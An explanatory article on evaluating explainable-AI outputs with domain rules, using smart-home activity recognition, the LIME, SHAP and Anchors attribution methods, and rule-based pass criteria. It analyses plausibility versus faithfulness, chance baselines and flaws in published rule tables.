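# Grading Model Explanations Against Domain Rules When No Reference Explanation Exists

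## What an explanation can be accurate about

Explainable AI is machine-learning research into why a model gave a particular output. It usually produces an explanation, which is a statement or a list of input features given as the reason for one output. For example, if a medical model predicts flu, the explanation might list the patient's sneezing and headache. Explanations are harder to grade than predictions because a tester can compare a prediction with the right answer but usually has no correct explanation to compare with. Some researchers therefore use domain knowledge to write down the evidence that should support each possible output, and they pass an explanation if it cites enough of that evidence. A pass could mean that the explanation is true of the model or only that it sounds sensible, depending on which of several meanings of "accurate" is used.

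### A bathing prediction at 15:24

In *Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems*, Das, Nishimura and colleagues (2021) used 92 days of records from one home with 28 motion sensors, three door sensors and two temperature sensors. They trained a neural network to classify thirty minutes of readings as one of ten activities, such as "cook", "sleep" or "bathing". A second program explained each classification in a sentence. One explanation for "bathing" was that there was movement in the hallway at 15:24 and in the shower area a minute later.

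**Grounding** is whether the facts in an explanation occur in the data that the model received. For example, anyone with the sensor log can check whether the shower sensor fired. This system's explanations are almost guaranteed to be grounded, since the program copies the sensor, its value and the time into a fixed template. A language model that writes its explanations freely could state facts that aren't in the data.

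**Plausibility** is how sensible an explanation is to a person who knows the domain. Such a person can judge whether movement near a shower supports "bathing" without seeing the classifier.

**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation reflects what made the model give its output. Here, it depends on whether the shower signal influenced the classifier's output, which we can't determine from the log or common sense.

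The answers can easily differ. Suppose the resident always fetches a towel from the closet before a shower, and a classifier has learned to rely on the closet sensor alone. One afternoon the closet and shower sensors fire but the sink sensor does not, and the classifier outputs "bathing".

| Explanation of "bathing" | Grounded? | Plausible? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement near the shower | Yes | Yes | No |
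| Movement in the closet | Yes | No | Yes |
| Movement at the bathroom sink | No | Yes | No |

The shower explanation is consistent with both the log and common sense, the closet explanation only with the log, and the sink explanation only with common sense. The closet explanation is the only one that is true of this classifier, but a reader who doesn't know about the towels would probably reject it.

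### Where the cited features come from

Das and colleagues took the content of their explanations from feature attribution rather than writing the explanations by hand. Feature attribution is a family of methods that score how much each input feature contributed to one output. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) define the result as a list of numbers, one per feature, each estimating that feature's importance for the prediction f(x). A common way to estimate this is to alter or remove feature j, run the model again, and record the change, f(x) − f(x without j). Three methods recur in work on rule-based grading.

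*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. The method makes many altered copies of an input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, with the copies nearest the original counting most. The weights in that sum are the explanation, and they describe the model only near that input.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP. The method starts at the model's average output, reveals the features one by one, and credits each with the resulting change in expected output. Because the credit depends on the order in which features are revealed, SHAP averages it over all possible orders.

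*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains a prediction with an if-then rule instead of a list of scores. It searches for a rule on a few features such that, when the rule holds, the output stays almost fixed whatever the values of the other features. In one sentiment classifier, the presence of both "not" and "bad" virtually guaranteed a positive prediction.

These methods gave different reasons for the 15:24 prediction. LIME paired the shower with the hallway, SHAP with the bathroom sink, and Anchors with the absence of movement near the front door. A variant of LIME that reports durations cited the shower area, the hallway and the area near the bathroom, for two minutes each.

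When Das and colleagues plotted LIME's scores for one "bathing" episode in this home, a bathroom motion sensor and the closet motion sensor both contributed strongly over many consecutive minutes. The closet sensor is not among the three sensors they list as expected for "bathing". LIME is an approximation, so the plot does not prove that the network relied on the closet sensor, but general knowledge about bathrooms cannot rule that out.

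### Why no reference explanation exists

The simplest reason no reference explanation exists is that datasets record labels but don't explain them. The records from this home list the sensor events and when each activity started and ended, but not which events justify labeling a given half hour as a bath.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues separate two meanings of "ground truth" for explanations. It can mean the features responsible for the label in the world, or the features that influence the model's prediction, including any spurious ones the model has picked up. Faithfulness concerns the second, so a dataset that records the first can't be used to measure it, and each model would need its own reference. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which deals with heat maps for image classifiers, calls ground truth on real-world data "fundamentally ill-defined" because a network may rely on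 shortcuts that no human would think of.

Inspecting a neural network's weights does not reveal its reasons either. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, attributes the lack of ground truth to the fact that a reference would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which the explanation was meant to supply. Experiments on the input help only partly. To remove a feature from natural data, a tester normally has to replace it with an invented value, and the model may then react to how unusual the new input is. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by using artificial datasets whose parts can be removed cleanly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes another method, in which a tester plants a known shortcut word in the training text, confirms that the trained model uses it, and checks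 whether an attribution method ranks it near the top. Both methods provide real reference explanations, but only for data that someone has built or altered for the purpose.

Finally, more than one explanation can be right. Suppose a classifier outputs "bathing" (1) if the shower sensor or the sink sensor fires, and 0 otherwise, and both have fired. If the shower sensor is silenced, the output stays at 1, so its removal score is 1 − 1 = 0. The sink sensor also scores 0. If a missing sensor counts as silent, SHAP gives each sensor one half, because whichever comes first in an ordering is credited with the whole change from 0 to 1, and each comes first in half the orderings. Anchors can return "the shower sensor fired" or "the sink sensor fired", since either rule fixes the output. All of these explanations are correct, but a grader who used any one of them as the reference would mark the others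 wrong. On a real network, it is much harder to tell whether two methods disagree harmlessly, as they do here, or because one of them has failed.

### Why human reasons do not fill the gap

For some text datasets, annotators have marked the words that justify each label. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses two such datasets on hate speech. On roughly 20,000 English posts, agreement among three annotators about which words mattered was 0.49 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On 7,000 Portuguese comments, two experts reached 0.75 on the labels but only 0.62 on the words. The usual practice is to keep the words that a majority chose as the reference, which discards the disagreement.

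The main defect of human annotations is that annotators mark what justifies the label to them, without any information about the model. Better agreement among annotators wouldn't fix this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that methods with good scores on automated tests often miss the words that people marked as evidence. The methods could be poor, but it is equally possible that the models don't process text the way annotators do, and we can't tell which from the human marks.

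Even the reasons people give for their own choices may not accurately describe how they made them. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychology experiments in which participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes the experimenters had secretly manipulated.

### The case against judging faithfulness by approval

Most later work takes the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, though the distinction is older. They objected that researchers kept measuring how convincing an explanation was (plausibility) and then writing as though they had measured whether it was true to the model's reasoning (faithfulness). In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation to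 be the model's actual reasoning. A convincing but false explanation may be the worst outcome in that case, worse than one that looks wrong.

Their central argument is that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Human approval therefore measures plausibility, whatever question raters are asked. This is slightly too strong, since someone who planted a shortcut in the training data does know part of what the model relies on. But they know it from the experiment, not from how convincing the explanation seems, so their approval still doesn't measure faithfulness.

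They also reject correct labels as a basis for the test. An explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a test built on what the model *should* have done favours explanations that look right. The *GNN-XAR* paper (2025), on recognising activities in smart homes, evaluates explanations only for correct predictions and describes evaluating those for wrong predictions as an open problem. If the resident was cooking and the model output "bathing", it is not obvious what a plausible explanation would be. Faithfulness can still be judged by whether the explanation identifies what made the model output "bathing".

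Explanations can help people make better decisions without being accurate about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and their decisions improve, although the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) describes a thought experiment that starts with an explanation that is both plausible and faithful to system A. If we replace A with system B, which reaches its decisions differently, and keep the same explanation, the explanation remains just as convincing but is no longer faithful.

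Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than requiring it to be perfect. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input where it is wrong.

### How recent work uses the distinction

Work from 2025 and 2026 has applied the same two terms, plausibility and faithfulness, to free-text explanations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a technique that produces written descriptions of what is happening inside a model. The paper argues that a description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful, so a check on it must be able to refute it. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2025) compares two systems that explain the same sensor events and finds the wording of the one that uses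 a language model more convincing, so an explanation can evidently become more plausible without any change in the evidence.

Grounding, or whether an explanation reports its source correctly, has become a separate check. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) describes a clinical system in which a language model puts the output of an attribution method into words. The evaluation splits the text into small claims, following a technique that checks each claim against a source. If the source is an attribution, its faithfulness to the model it explains still has to be tested separately.

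Deciding what to measure instead of approval is harder. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that Jacovi and Goldberg left the operational details open, and proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, with those predictions scored against the model's actual behaviour.

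The proxies sometimes rank explanations differently, which is the subject of *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). The results of Muscato and colleagues include an example. On the English posts, the training set-up whose highlights best matched the annotators' (an overlap score of 0.681) lost 0.406 in confidence when the highlighted words were deleted. Another set-up had an overlap of only 0.504 but lost 0.479, so its highlights were more faithful by that test. The order reverses on a companion test that keeps only the highlighted words.

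### What a rule-based grade measures

A rule about expected evidence takes the explanation and the predicted label as input, while a grounding check takes the explanation and the recorded data. Neither check runs the model. If two models give the same output on the same input, with the same explanation, a rule-based grade must be the same for both, even if the explanation is true of only one. So the grade directly measures plausibility, and also grounding if the grader consults the recorded data. Das and colleagues call an explanation "accurate" when it is "sensible or credible", and they say the term does not in itself mean that the explanation captures the classifier's inner workings.

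A pass can still be evidence of faithfulness. The network's "bathing" outputs were right 81% of the time, so it presumably responds to something to do with the bathroom, and an explanation that cites the shower has a fair chance of being true. The strength of the evidence depends on how often unfaithful explanations also pass. If 90% of faithful explanations pass a rule and 80% of unfaithful ones do, a pass multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.13, which is only weak evidence. Unfaithful explanations could easily pass that often, since a program that sees only the word "bathing" and always answers "the shower" would pass every time.

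A fail is also ambiguous. When an explanation cites the closet, either the attribution method has misread the classifier or the classifier does rely on the closet. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a person looking at a surprising explanation cannot confidently say which. In their 2016 paper on LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation for one post cited the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". A rule set of religious vocabulary would have failed the explanation that revealed the classifier's reliance on irrelevant words.

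## Writing rules for the evidence an explanation should cite

A rule set lists the evidence that should support each label and specifies how much of that evidence an explanation must cite to pass. Das and colleagues wrote one for the home with the 15:24 "bathing" prediction. They published the full set in a table of eight rows, so anyone can check which explanations would pass.

### Eight lists for one home

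The records come from a home that CASAS, a smart-home research project, calls "Milan". Most of the project's motion sensors cover a circle about a metre across, while a few cover a whole room. An outside annotator supplied the activity labels, and Das and colleagues merged the original 15 into 10.

The neural network receives the state of 33 sensors in each of 30 minutes, or 990 values. Each value is a possible feature, such as "the front door was open at 14:01". Few people would read an explanation with hundreds of these, so Das and colleagues kept at most three. For LIME and SHAP they took the three features that contributed most, and for Anchors the first three conditions of its rule. LIME+, their variant of LIME that reports durations, also favours citing different sensors over repeating one.

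To grade the results, they hand-picked the sensors close to where each activity happens. In the sensor names, M stands for motion, D for door and T for temperature.

| Predicted activity | Sensors that count as expected evidence |
|---|---|
| Bathing | M013, M017, M018 |
| Bed to toilet | M013, M017, M019, M020, M021, M024, M028 |
| Take medicine | M003, M012, M014, M015, M016, M022, M023, D003 |
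| Leave home | M001, M002, D001 |
| Work | M007 |
| Sleep | M019, M020, M021, M024, M028 |
| Cook | M012, M014, M015, M016, M022, M023, D003 |
| Relax | M004, M005, M006, M026, M027 |

An explanation passes if at least one of its features comes from a sensor listed for the predicted label, whether or not the prediction is correct. Das and colleagues call the table an approximation and say they found it "to work very well in practice".

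### The scores

SHAP had the highest pass rate, at 92.2%, followed by Anchors at 87.4%, LIME+ at about 73% (inferred from the reported test statistics), and LIME at 64.1%. Das and colleagues describe the sample as 167 explanations, but this must mean 167 per method, since the degrees of freedom in their main test correspond to 668 grades.

That test was a one-way analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. The averages differed significantly (F(3,664) = 18.31, p < 0.001). In follow-up comparisons, SHAP and Anchors each beat both versions of LIME. SHAP and Anchors differed by eight explanations, but Das and colleagues do not report that difference as significant.

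Das and colleagues say the data are normally distributed with equal variances and cite two checks with p < 0.001, but a small p-value in those checks is evidence against the assumption. Pass/fail marks can't follow a normal distribution anyway. The ANOVA also treats the four sets of grades as independent, although all four methods explained the same instances.

The main result still holds. SHAP passed on about 154 instances and LIME on about 107. SHAP failed on only 13, so LIME passed on at most 13 instances where SHAP failed. Even in that worst case, SHAP would have passed on 60 instances where LIME failed, and a split of 60 to 13 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

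SHAP is much slower, though. It took 695 seconds per explanation on a desktop processor, against about six for LIME.

In this paper, "accurate" means sensible or credible. The abstract of the 2023 revision uses "sensible" instead, says that machine-learning experts assessed sensibility, and still gives SHAP's result as 92%. "Sensible" is the better word, because a reader who sees "92% accurate" will probably assume that somebody checked the explanations against the network.

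### A user study of explanations that had already passed

Das and colleagues then asked 144 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to imagine that they were remotely monitoring a patient with dementia. For each activity, participants saw one explanation from each of the four methods and a bare label such as "The activity is 'bathing'". Twelve people judged each activity.

The study used 93 activities and included only those for which all four explanations had passed the rule. This was a reasonable way to compare styles of explanation without mixing in differences in pass rate. But it means the study can't validate the rule set, because participants never saw the explanations that failed and might have found some of them convincing.

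The main result was that people preferred an explanation to the bare label 84.3% of the time (83% in the revision's abstract). This is only slightly above the 80% that random choice would give, since four of the five options were explanations. The significance test compares 84.3% with 15.7%, as though there had been only two options.

The ratings are more informative. Participants thought that all four kinds of explanation justified the activity better than the label alone did. They were more confident in the system's tracking after reading SHAP or Anchors explanations than after the label alone. But with LIME and LIME+, they were less inclined to believe that the system had identified the activity correctly than when they saw no explanation, even though every label in the study was correct. All of these explanations had passed, so the rule is a rough measure even of plausibility, and a pass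 does not guarantee that ordinary readers will find an explanation convincing.

Das and colleagues illustrate the doubts about LIME by quoting an explanation of "cooking" that cites a high reading on the kitchen thermostat and then a moderate one on the bathroom thermostat. None of the lists in the published table includes a thermostat, so this explanation should have failed and never reached participants. Participants may have seen a version that also cited a listed sensor, or the grading may have departed from the table. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

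### Problems with the table

The table lists no temperature sensors, which affects the comparison between methods because LIME cited temperature more often than SHAP or Anchors did. *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* (2024) places Milan's temperature sensor T001 in the kitchen near the stove, and a hot stove is surely sensible evidence of cooking. Some of LIME's temperature explanations should fail, such as one for "sleep" that cites low temperatures in the kitchen. But an unknown part of LIME's lower score is due to the table's omission of these sensors.

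Every sensor on the "cook" list is also on the "take medicine" list, which adds only M003, so any explanation that passes for "cook" would also pass for "take medicine". If the network mistook cooking for taking medicine, an explanation that cited the pantry door would still pass. The "sleep" list is likewise contained in the "bed to toilet" list.

This is understandable, since people do take pills in kitchens. *Know Thy Neighbors* (Srivatsa P and Plötz, 2023) lists different activities triggering the same sensors among the general difficulties of smart homes. Telling such activities apart takes more than location. The original labels separate morning from evening medicines, for instance, so the time of day might help. For "bed to toilet", a rule could require one sensor near the bed and one in the bathroom.

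"Eat" and "other" have no expected evidence, so no explanation of them could pass under the printed rule. SHAP failed on only 13 instances, so at most 13 of the 167 can have had either label. Yet "other" is the most common activity in the data, so Das and colleagues must have left most of these instances out or graded them differently. "Other" is hard for any rule set to cover because it mixes unrelated activities. "Eat" is easier, and it is a pity that it has no list, because the network found only 38% of the meals and explanations would be especially useful there.

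As stated, the rule checks which sensor an explanation cites but not the sensor's value. One SHAP explanation for "sleep" at 01:35 cited a closed pantry door, no movement near the fridge and a low kitchen temperature, and it failed. If the network had output "cook" and SHAP had cited the same three features, the explanation would have passed because the pantry door is on the "cook" list, even though a closed pantry door is not a sensible reason to conclude that someone is cooking. (The explanations mention a front door, a coat cabinet and a pantry. D001 belongs to "leave home" and D002 is the coat cabinet, so D003 must be the pantry.)

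This loophole helps only some of the methods. LIME and LIME+ never cited the absence of movement, whereas Anchors used events that had occurred to explain activities only 65.5% of the time, and SHAP did so 83.2% of the time. It is unknown how many of Anchors' and SHAP's passes depended on a silent sensor, but any that did widened the gap with LIME, as did the missing thermostats.

**Labels can cover more than their names suggest.** *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* also merges Milan's original labels into broader ones. Its "work" includes chores and desk time, and its "bathing" includes all activity in either bathroom. Das and colleagues follow an earlier scheme, which may define these labels differently. If it defines "work" the same way, the "work" list is too short, because an explanation of vacuuming would have to cite M007, which is near the desk, to pass. A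 rule writer should start from a label's definition, not its name.

Papers can disagree about where a sensor is. Das and colleagues count M013 as a bathroom sensor, and *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* puts it near the bathroom sink. *Privacy Mining from IoT-based Smart Homes* (2018) and *PDS* (2020) both place M013 in the bedroom and say that the floor plan confirms it. Both papers study what an eavesdropper could infer from the sensor signals. If M013 is in the bedroom, an explanation that supports "bathing" with M013 alone would fail.

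### What three random sensors would score

A pass rate means little unless you know how easy it is to pass. Das and colleagues report no chance baseline, so the baseline figures here are calculated from their lists, not taken from the paper.

Suppose an explainer picks three different sensors at random from the 33. There are C(33,3) = 5,456 ways to do this, where C(n,3) is the number of ways to choose three things from n. If the label has k sensors on its list, C(33−k,3) of those choices miss the list completely. The chance of passing is therefore

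1 − C(33−k,3) / C(33,3).

For "bathing", k is 3, so 30 sensors are not on the list and C(30,3) = 4,060 choices include no listed sensor. The chance of passing is 1 − 4,060/5,456, or about 26%.

| Activity | Sensors on the list (k) | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 9% |
| Bathing, leave home | 3 | 26% |
| Sleep, relax | 5 | 40% |
| Cook, bed to toilet | 7 | 52% |
| Take medicine | 8 | 58% |

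The average over the eight activities is 38%. The correct baseline for the published scores depends on how often each label occurred among the 167 instances, which the paper doesn't report. But it can't be higher than 58%, so SHAP and Anchors clearly beat chance whatever the mixture. LIME's 64% also beats it, though not by much if the sample happened to contain a lot of cooking and medicine. (Random choice is an easy opponent, of course, next to an explainer that sees only the label.)

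The baseline also differs between methods. LIME sometimes cites the same sensor at two different minutes, which leaves it with only two distinct sensors. Two random sensors pass 27% of the time on average, instead of 38%. LIME+ tends to avoid repeats, so it might score higher than LIME simply because it has more chances to cite a sensor on the list.

Given these numbers, it makes sense to report pass rates separately for each label, next to the chance baseline for that label. A 60% pass rate would be strong evidence that the explanations are better than chance for "work", but almost no evidence of that for "take medicine". When a rule writer adds sensors to a list to be fair to unusual explanations, random explanations also become more likely to pass.

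### Where the rules can come from

Location is the easiest source to write rules from. Anyone with a floor plan can write the lists in an afternoon, and a critic can check them against the same plan. But location can't distinguish between two activities that happen in the same room.

Rules can also draw on common knowledge about the activities themselves. *DeXAR* (Arrotta, Civitarese and Bettini, 2022) converts sensor data into images, applies explanation methods designed for image classifiers, and turns the resulting heat maps into sentences. It evaluates these explanations on two datasets, once against common knowledge and once with users. A disagreement between the two evaluations can expose a bad rule, which was impossible in the user study limited to explanations that had passed.

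Experts are worth their cost when the domain has exceptions that outsiders don't know, but they have to be experts in that domain. A machine-learning researcher can tell whether a sentence about a shower sounds sensible, but only the resident or a carer would know that the towels are in the closet. In medicine or law, published criteria can supply some of this knowledge, and they have the advantage that nobody wrote them with a particular model in mind.

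A rule writer could also extract the lists from the sensor records. *Privacy Mining from IoT-based Smart Homes* did something similar to locate the bedroom. From six days of records, it drew four lists of sensors that fired between 2 am and 6 am and kept the set that recurred in at least half of them: M013, M020, M021, M025 and M028. M025 is the closet sensor, which is on none of Das and colleagues' lists. Extracted rules will catch habits like this that a floor plan misses. But the model learned from the same records. If the closet sensor predicts baths only because of where one person keeps the towels, the model may learn that shortcut, the extracted rule may include it, and an explanation that cites the sensor will pass without anyone noticing the problem.

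Language models are the newest option for writing the rules. Fiori, Civitarese and Bettini (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models*, use them to compare explanations of activities in smart homes, and a model that can judge such explanations could presumably also draft a table of expected evidence. This would be quick and scale to hundreds of labels. It is risky if a language model also writes the explanations, because both would draw on the same general ideas about what bathing looks like, and an explanation could match the rules without reflecting what the classifier did. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* found that such explanations appealed more to users but warns that people may rely on them too much, and rules based on the same ideas would not catch this problem.

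It is better to write rules about places than about sensor names. T001 is near the stove in Milan, but *Layout Agnostic Human Activity Recognition in Smart Homes* places T001 in a bedroom in Aruba, another CASAS home. A rule such as "a temperature sensor in the kitchen" can be reused in other homes. It won't always be right, because assumptions that hold in one home may not hold in the next, as Srivatsa P and Plötz point out.

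### How much evidence is enough

Das and colleagues require an explanation to cite at least one listed sensor. A stricter rule could require most or all of the cited features to be on the list. The paper prints four explanations of the same "cooking" episode, which show how the choice of rule affects the grades. The grades below assume that the motion sensors near the pantry, at the kitchen entrance and in the kitchen are among the six sensors on the "cook" list.

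| Method | Evidence cited for "cooking" | On the list | Any | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Kitchen thermostat high; bathroom thermostat moderate (twice) | 0 of 3 | Fail | Fail |
| LIME+ | Kitchen thermostat high; bathroom thermostat moderate; pantry door open | 1 of 3 | Pass | Fail |
| Anchors | Movement near the pantry; movement near the bathroom sink; no movement in the living room | 1 of 3 | Pass | Fail |
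| SHAP | Movement on the TV room couch; movement at the kitchen entrance; movement in the kitchen | 2 of 3 | Pass | Pass |

Three of the four explanations pass under "any", only SHAP's passes under "most", and none passes under "all". If someone adds the stove thermostat to the "cook" list, LIME's explanation also passes under "any", and LIME+'s also passes under "most". The verdict on LIME+ therefore depends on the choice of threshold and the contents of the list, neither of which has anything to do with how well LIME+ describes the network.

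The "any" criterion passes an explanation if at least one cited sensor is relevant. The argument for it is that lists of relevant sensors are always incomplete and people do more than one thing in half an hour at home. A person who is cooking may well sit down on the couch for a minute. If the network used that signal, an accurate explanation should mention it, and a strict criterion would penalize the method for doing so. The argument against "any" is that an explanation can pass with one relevant sensor and two absurd ones. The Anchors explanation for "cooking" passes despite citing the bathroom sink.

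Stricter criteria also make passing by chance much less likely. Three randomly chosen sensors pass 38% of the time on average under "any", about 6% under "most", and 0.3% under "all". But a strict criterion needs lists that are long enough. With only M007 on the "work" list, no explanation that cites three different sensors could pass under "most".

A criterion can also vary with the label. One suggestion is that "bed to toilet" should require one sensor near the bed and one in the bathroom. If the first group contains the five sensors from the "sleep" list and the second contains M013 and M017, random explanations would pass about 5% of the time instead of 52%, and an explanation citing only the bed would no longer pass. This seems better than making the criterion stricter for every activity. A weighted score could also replace the pass mark, but someone would have to choose the weights.

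### Evidence against the label

A feature may be missing from the list because it is irrelevant to the label or because it is evidence against it. The rule Das and colleagues used does not distinguish between these cases. It would pass an explanation of "sleep" that cited movement in the bed, movement at the stove and an open front door.

A rule set can pair sensors with their states and mark some of the pairs as contradicting an activity. Movement in the bedroom would support "sleep", movement at the stove would contradict it, and the bathroom temperature would do neither. An explanation that cited a contradicting pair could fail outright, or a grader could look at it again.

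Failing an explanation outright because it cites evidence that contradicts the label is probably too harsh here. Srivatsa P and Plötz note that walking out of the home takes about five seconds while sleep can last ten hours, but Das and colleagues use a 30-minute window for every activity. A window labelled "leave home" can easily contain evidence of something else. If the network responded to that evidence, the contradiction reflects the network's actual behavior and should be reported.

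Listing states would also close the loophole for silent sensors, but the rules about silence need some care. One of the failed explanations for "sleep", from Anchors, cited a lack of movement in the living room, near the pantry and in the hallway, starting at 01:35. This is pretty good evidence that someone is asleep, but the location table can't credit it. However, most sensors in a home are inactive for most of the day, so if silence anywhere outside the bedroom counted as support for "sleep", nearly any random selection of motion sensors at night would pass. A sensible compromise might be to count silence only alongside some positive sign, such as earlier movement near the bed.

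### Evidence that nobody expected

The closet sensor is the obvious test case because LIME gave it so much weight for "bathing". A grader could fail an explanation that cites only the closet, or add the closet to the list of evidence an explanation should cite once its importance became clear.

Both options have drawbacks. Failing the explanation penalizes the attribution method for what may be a correct report about the network. Adding the closet to the rules fits them to the model, and if the rule writer does this every time something unexpected turns up, every explanation will eventually pass and the grade will be uninformative.

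A third mark, "unexpected", avoids the choice. An explanation with this mark would neither pass nor fail until someone had investigated it. They would first ask whether the resident's habits account for the closet, then silence the closet sensor in the input to see whether the network's output changes. The second step tests faithfulness and is no longer a rule about evidence. This process takes more work, but only for the explanations marked "unexpected", which are likely to contain the most interesting errors.

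### Fixing the rules before grading

These decisions can change the scores, so it matters when the rule writer makes them. Someone who has already seen the explanations knows that adding the stove thermostat will help LIME and that requiring movement will hurt Anchors. Das and colleagues do not say whether they fixed their lists before looking at the explanations. Nothing in the paper suggests that they tuned the lists to favour SHAP, but a reader cannot rule it out.

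The rule writer can develop the lists on one part of the data, freeze them, and grade explanations from the rest. A second person can write lists independently to show how much of the table is one person's opinion. Mistakes, such as a missing thermostat, will still turn up after the freeze. The rule writer should correct them and publish the scores under both versions.

This advice helps only if the rules are published. Kamal and Kubincova (2023), in *Behave-XAI*, apply LIME and SHAP to a recurrent neural network that estimates how engaged school students are from weather, physiological and classroom sensors. They say that a set of classification rules must separate accurate explanations from inaccurate ones, and then say that one can tag an explanation by its "outward credibility". They don't list their rules or provide a passing criterion or scores. In their example, an explanation that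 cites how long a student sat and the room temperature is sensible. One that also cites the outside temperature is sensible too, because good students are reluctant to leave their seats even in nice weather. They give no example of an explanation that would fail.

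## Scoring how much of the cited evidence fits the predicted label

Das and colleagues passed any explanation that cited at least one listed sensor, even if the rest of its evidence made no sense. In *Explainable Activity Recognition over Interpretable Models*, Bettini, Civitarese and Fiori (2021) proposed a finer grade, the Explanation Score, which counts all the cited evidence and gives more weight to evidence that mattered more to the classifier. They used it as a temporary substitute for a user study because the Covid-19 pandemic had kept them from recruiting enough people.

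### How the score works

The evidence consists of "semantic states", such as "the stove is on". For on/off sensors, Bettini and colleagues keep only the informative state, so an open medicine drawer can appear in an explanation but a closed one can't. This avoids the loophole that let explanations pass because of inactive sensors.

The classifier receives numeric features that describe each state. A state that still holds has a value of 1, and this value falls over time after the state ends. A feature's relevance is this value multiplied by the feature's importance in the trained classifier, and the explanation cites every feature whose relevance exceeds a threshold.

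The rules take the form of an ontology, which is a formal table of concepts and the relations between them. It lists the states that "partially explain" each activity. A cited state adds its relevance to the total if it partially explains the predicted activity, and subtracts it otherwise. Dividing the total by the sum of the absolute relevances gives the score:

Score = (relevance of fitting states − relevance of other states) / (sum of absolute relevances)

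Suppose the classifier outputs "cooking", and the explanation cites the fridge with a relevance of 0.9, the stove with 0.6 and the television with 0.5. The fridge and the stove fit, but the television doesn't, so the score is

(0.9 + 0.6 − 0.5) / (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 1.0 / 2.0 = 0.5.

The score runs from −1 to 1. Bettini and colleagues rescale it to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 becomes (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75. The rescaled score is easier to interpret because it is the share of the cited relevance that belongs to fitting states (here 1.5 out of 2.0). All scores from here on use the 0-to-1 scale.

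If the television's relevance were 3.0 instead of 0.5, the score would fall to 1.5 / 4.5, or 0.33, but the explanation would still pass the one-sensor rule.

The score does not account for what an explanation leaves out. An explanation of "cooking" that cites only the fridge gets a perfect 1. An explanation that cites nothing gets 0, the same as one in which every cited state is wrong.

A high score is also harder to get by chance than a pass under the one-sensor rule. If an explainer picks states at random, its average score equals the fraction of all states that fit the label, no matter how many it picks. In the published lists for the Milan home, 8 of the 33 sensors fit "take medicine", so random explanations would average 0.24. An explanation with three random sensors would pass the one-sensor rule 58% of the time.

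A fairer baseline would pick at random from the states that occurred in the window. A person who is cooking mostly sets off kitchen sensors, so most of those states tend to fit "cooking". If three of the four states fit, this baseline averages 0.75 without using any information about the classifier. Bettini and colleagues report neither baseline.

### Who wrote the ontology

The data came from 12 volunteers in a controlled smart home. The researchers told them only where things were and which activities to do. Members of the research group wrote the ontology without knowing how the volunteers had performed the activities, which was a good precaution because it stopped them from turning one volunteer's habits into a rule. The paper doesn't say whether the ontology's writers had seen any of the classifier's explanations, which would matter just as much.

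In this ontology, opening the fridge partially explains both cooking and taking medicines, but not watching television. Some entries are groups of states, such as sitting on a kitchen chair and handling a fork, which together partially explain eating. However, the printed formula scores states one at a time and doesn't show how to credit a group.

Arrotta's doctoral thesis, *Neuro-Symbolic AI Approaches for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition*, gives a later version. In it, the cooker, microwave and oven partially explain only "preparing a hot meal", while the places where food is kept partially explain both hot and cold meals.

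The score counts each cited state as either fitting the predicted activity or not, with no neutral option. A television being on is compatible with "preparing a cold meal" but doesn't help explain it, so it lowers the score as much as a state that contradicts the activity would.

Arrotta also plans to apply the score to classifiers with built-in domain knowledge. That would require a second, separately written ontology. If the same ontology shaped both the classifier and the grade, a high score might show only that both relied on the same rules.

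### A case where the score agreed with the mathematics

Bettini and colleagues compared two classifiers, a random forest and a linear support vector machine (SVM). The classifiers recognised activities about equally well, but the SVM's explanations scored higher.

The reason is fairly clearly that the random forest's importances are the same whatever activity it predicts, so a drawer that helps to tell medicines from meals can turn up in an explanation of "watching TV". The linear SVM has separate weights for each pair of activities, so its importances could be calculated for the predicted activity.

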